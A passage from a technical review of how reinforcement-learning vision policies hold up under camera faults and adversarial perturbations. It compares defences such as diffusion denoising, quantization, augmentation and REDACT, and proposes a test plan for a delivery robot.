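Suppose heavy compression occurs on one trip in 100 and reduces the reward by a fifth, while a 3° tilt of the camera occurs on one trip in 10,000 and eliminates the reward. The expected loss per trip is then 0.2% of the reward from compression and 0.01% from the tilt. An operator worried about faults should fix the compression first, but an attacker would choose the tilt because it does more damage when it occurs.

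Neither Korkmaz nor Sun and colleagues estimated how often such faults occur, so their experiments provide only L in this sum. An operator can estimate p by measuring how far cameras have tilted after a few months of use and recording how much the network compresses the video on days when the connection is poor. If crashes matter more than reward, L can be the probability of a crash.

If nobody has a reason to attack a robot, computed patterns add very little to this sum, because random noise almost never lines up with the worst direction, as the noise column above shows. The best protection for such a robot may be a stiffer camera mount and a clean lens.

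### Cleaning the image before the policy uses it

A defence can try to undo a change regardless of what caused it. Sun and colleagues trained the diffusion model in their defence, DMBP, on clean data only, then tested the defence on four of Korkmaz's ordinary changes. The last column for each game gives the share of the undefended DQN's lost points that DMBP recovered.

| Change | Pong: DQN | With DMBP | Recovered | Freeway: DQN | With DMBP | Recovered |
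|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Brightness and contrast | −21 | 20 | 98% | 23 | 27.2 | 38% |
| Blur | −21 | 20 | 98% | 18 | 33.2 | 94% |
| Rotation by 1° | −20 | 14.6 | 84% | 26.6 | 27.6 | 13% |
| Shift by one pixel | −21 | 17.8 | 92% | 26 | 27.2 | 15% |

The Pong scores support Sun and colleagues' argument that a denoiser can repair ordinary changes. In Freeway, DMBP repairs blur but recovers few of the points lost to rotation and the shift. Using the denoiser can't by itself explain the missing points, since the agent scores 33.2 with it under blur, close to the undisturbed 34.1. So either DMBP doesn't straighten and recentre the Freeway screen well, or it changes something else while doing so.

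For the larger changes in Korkmaz's Pong tests, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned DMBP's diffusion model on randomly rotated or shifted images. DMBP then scored 20 under the 3° rotation and 18.8 under the larger shift. This required knowing the type of fault in advance, and they don't report whether the fine-tuned version still handles other faults. DMBP also remains vulnerable to SHIFT.

Luu and colleagues simplify the observation instead of repairing it. One method is to round each brightness value to one of a few levels. If each level covers 32 values, 100 and 103 both fall in the range from 96 to 127, so the policy gets the same input for both. But 127 and 128 fall in different ranges, so rounding increases the difference between them from 1 to 32.

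They prove a bound for policies whose output changes at a limited rate. If T is the transformation, used in training and afterwards, the loss of value under the strongest adversary is at most

ζ · max over s and ŝ in B(s) of ‖T(s) − T(ŝ)‖₂

where ζ is a constant. If T gives the same result for every allowed ŝ as for s, the policy loses nothing. But B(s) contains only images within the norm budget, so the bound doesn't cover ordinary changes. Brightening a screen by 40 grey levels, for instance, moves almost every pixel into another range. Luu and colleagues report success against several attacks with vector quantization, which replaces values with the nearest entries from a limited list. They tested it on simulated robots with numerical observations, not images.

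### Training on the faults themselves

Developers can also add faults to the training images, which is called augmentation. Kirdwichai and colleagues tested how much this helps with faults that were not in training. They trained the same ordinary network several times in simulation, each time on either clean depth images or images with one kind of corruption, then tested each version on all of these image types. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the robot completed the course with each corruption at its strongest. The last row shows their own method, REDACT.

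| Training images | Clean | Wrong pixels | Gaussian noise | Missing areas | Vine in view |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean only | 85.9 | 9.3 | 37.3 | 4.4 | 38.1 |
| With wrong pixels | 91.1 | 87.0 | 84.0 | 13.4 | 46.9 |
| With Gaussian noise | 88.0 | 66.3 | 86.3 | 17.3 | 41.4 |
| With missing areas | 77.9 | 35.6 | 72.1 | 69.2 | 41.3 |
| With a vine | 88.3 | 1.9 | 25.3 | 3.5 | 83.0 |
| REDACT, clean only | 96.0 | 91.2 | 93.0 | 47.6 | 65.7 |

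Augmentation works well against the corruption used in training. Its benefit carries over between the two kinds of pixel noise, but much less to missing areas or to a vine hanging in front of the camera. Training with the vine cut the robot's success rate with wrong pixels from 9.3% to 1.9%. The side effects that Korkmaz attributes to adversarial training can therefore also arise from training against an ordinary fault.

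REDACT combines a different network design with a check for inconsistent parts of the image. It divides the network's features into 24 cells and trains each cell to predict the same summary of the whole image. When the policy runs, REDACT compares each cell's prediction with the median of the others and ignores any cell whose prediction differs by more than it did in 99% of clean images. With a vine in view, turning this check on raised the same trained network's success rate from 39.0% to 65.7%. Under Gaussian noise, the network did equally well without the check, so its performance there comes from the design.

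Kirdwichai and colleagues point out that a corruption may escape the check if it moves all the predictions together. A tilted camera or a change in brightness might do that, and they tested neither on a colour or greyscale camera. They also didn't test the check against an attacker, who could search for a pattern that keeps the cells in agreement.

### Detectors, and defences that do more harm than the attack

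The number of cells REDACT ignores can also serve as an alarm. Kirdwichai and colleagues measured the probability that a random corrupted image has a higher count than a random clean one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The probability was 0.95 for the vine and 0.94 for missing areas, but 0.73 for wrong pixels and 0.51 for Gaussian noise. The alarm therefore works for damage concentrated in part of the image. The detectors that Sun and colleagues tried in Freeway missed a different kind of change, constant tilts and shifts.

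The robot's response to an alarm matters as much as the alarm itself. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) compared inference-time defences, which process the observation without retraining the policy. They tested them in LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task, and Highway, a driving simulation. For each setting, they ran 120 episodes at each of five attack budgets from 0 to 0.05. The score is the area under the curve of return against budget, divided by the same area for the undefended, unattacked agent. A score of 1 means no loss, and a negative score means the agent's return was below zero overall.

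The table gives some of their results. SAC is a training method that here controls continuous quantities.

| Task, agent and attack | No defence | Averaging three observations | Rounding to 4 bits | Clipping outliers | Detector |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LunarLander, DQN, fast gradient sign | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.547 | −0.453 | −2.018 |
| LunarLander, SAC, PGD | 0.590 | 0.752 | 0.346 | −0.846 | −0.634 |
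| Highway, DQN, PGD | 0.989 | 0.993 | 0.911 | 0.988 | 0.979 |
| Highway, SAC, PGD | 1.004 | 0.530 | 0.979 | 0.302 | 0.170 |

In LunarLander, clipping and the detector did far more harm than the attacks. The detector replaces a suspicious observation with the last one it accepted, so after a false alarm the spacecraft steers by old information. REDACT's response is milder, since with thresholds at the 99th percentile it ignores an average of 0.24 of the 24 cells in each clean image. The robot then completes the course about as often as it does without the check.

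Averaging is a less consistent defence than Mohan and colleagues describe. It helps SAC in LunarLander but nearly halves SAC's score in Highway, where the attack does no damage. Averaging delays the agent's view of any change, which may explain the drop. The gains may also be overstated, because the attacks calculate gradients through the policy and not through the defence. An attacker who knew about the averaging could allow for it.

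Rounding to 4 bits lowers the score in all four rows. The apparent conflict with the results of Luu and colleagues may arise because Mohan and colleagues apply the rounding to policies trained without it, whereas the method of Luu and colleagues also allows training on transformed observations.

A third Highway agent, trained with PPO, scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and with every defence. An agent that uses its observations would be unlikely to get this result. The PPO agent may have learned one action that works reasonably well whatever happens, like the Freeway agent that always moves forward.

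RoAd-RL tests only adversarial attacks, and its agents receive 8 or 25 numbers, such as speeds and positions, rather than images. Its results show that a defence also needs testing on undisturbed observations, but they don't show which defence would help against a blurred camera.

### A test plan for a delivery robot

Suppose a delivery robot drives along pavements, and its policy chooses an action ten times a second from a front camera's image. The robot earns reward for progress and loses it for collisions. Its developers want to test the exact network they plan to release, first in a simulator and then, for a few settings, on a closed course.

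Testing should start with undisturbed runs, with and without each defence, and runs in which the policy gets a blank image instead of the camera image. If the robot does as well with the blank image, the course is too easy to test its use of the camera.

The table gives starting ranges for the ordinary changes. They include Korkmaz's strongest geometric and blur settings, scaled to image width, and the ranges Kirdwichai and colleagues used for missing areas and occlusion. They leave out Korkmaz's harshest darkening, which may erase objects. Developers should replace these ranges once they have measured real faults on their own cameras.

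| Change | Range |
|---|---|
| Brightness | 60 grey levels darker to 60 brighter |
| Contrast | 0.5 to 2 times the original |
| Rotation | 5° left to 5° right |
| Shift | Up to 3% of the image width in each direction |
| Perspective | Corners move by up to 4% of the image width |
| Median blur | Window of up to 6% of the image width |
| JPEG compression | Quality 90 down to 10 |
| Missing areas | Up to 20% of pixels |
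| Strip across the view | In up to 20% of images |

The simulator should apply each change to the full camera image before cropping or shrinking it, as a real fault would. Testing nine changes at ten settings each, with 100 runs per setting, takes 9,000 runs. For the accident estimate, the developers would weight the results by how often each setting occurs in practice. For the attacker estimate, they would take the worst setting of each change and repeat it in new runs, since the worst of many noisy averages is partly due to chance. They should also test a few combinations of changes, such as blur in low light.

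Testing adversarial perturbations at budgets of 1/255, 3/255, 5/255 and 15/255 would allow comparison with published results. In the driving simulator AirSim, Sun and colleagues found that pedestrians remained in the images even under PGD noise at 15/255, so the policy could still be expected to brake. The attacks should include PGD and PA-AD, both with full knowledge of the defences. To test what an attacker can do without access to the policy, the developers could compute a fixed pattern on a separately trained policy and compare its effect with that of Gaussian noise of equal ℓ2 size. Separately, they should erase a pedestrian from the images by hand and check whether a second sensor makes the robot stop.

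An average score can hide rare failures. If nine runs score 100 and one crashes and scores 0, the average is 90, but the average of the worst tenth is 0. The developers should report both averages, along with the impact and the number of collisions. They should also report results for each severity, not just the area under a curve. With the budgets in RoAd-RL, a policy that scores 100 at the first four budgets and 0 at the last still has a normalised area of 0.75.

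A reasonable pass mark would require that the defences reduce the undisturbed reward by at most 2%, that no ordinary setting within the range lowers the reward by more than 10%, and that the robot completes 300 runs at each worst setting without a collision. If the true collision rate at one of these settings were 1%, the chance of 300 clean runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A pass would therefore be good evidence that the rate at that setting is below 1%, though a rate just under 1% would still mean almost ten collisions in every thousand trips with that fault.

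The developers could set a separate pass mark for the adversarial tests, depending on who can access the video stream. If the camera signs its images, a failure under PGD at 5/255 is less urgent than a failure under a 2° tilt. Without a signature, a failure under the fixed pattern is more worrying, because that attack requires so little of the attacker.

A pass wouldn't cover a fault missing from the table, such as raindrops on the lens, because robustness to one corruption often doesn't carry over to another. It also wouldn't rule out a better attack than the ones the developers tried. It would apply only to the network they tested, so they would need to repeat the tests after retraining it or changing the camera.
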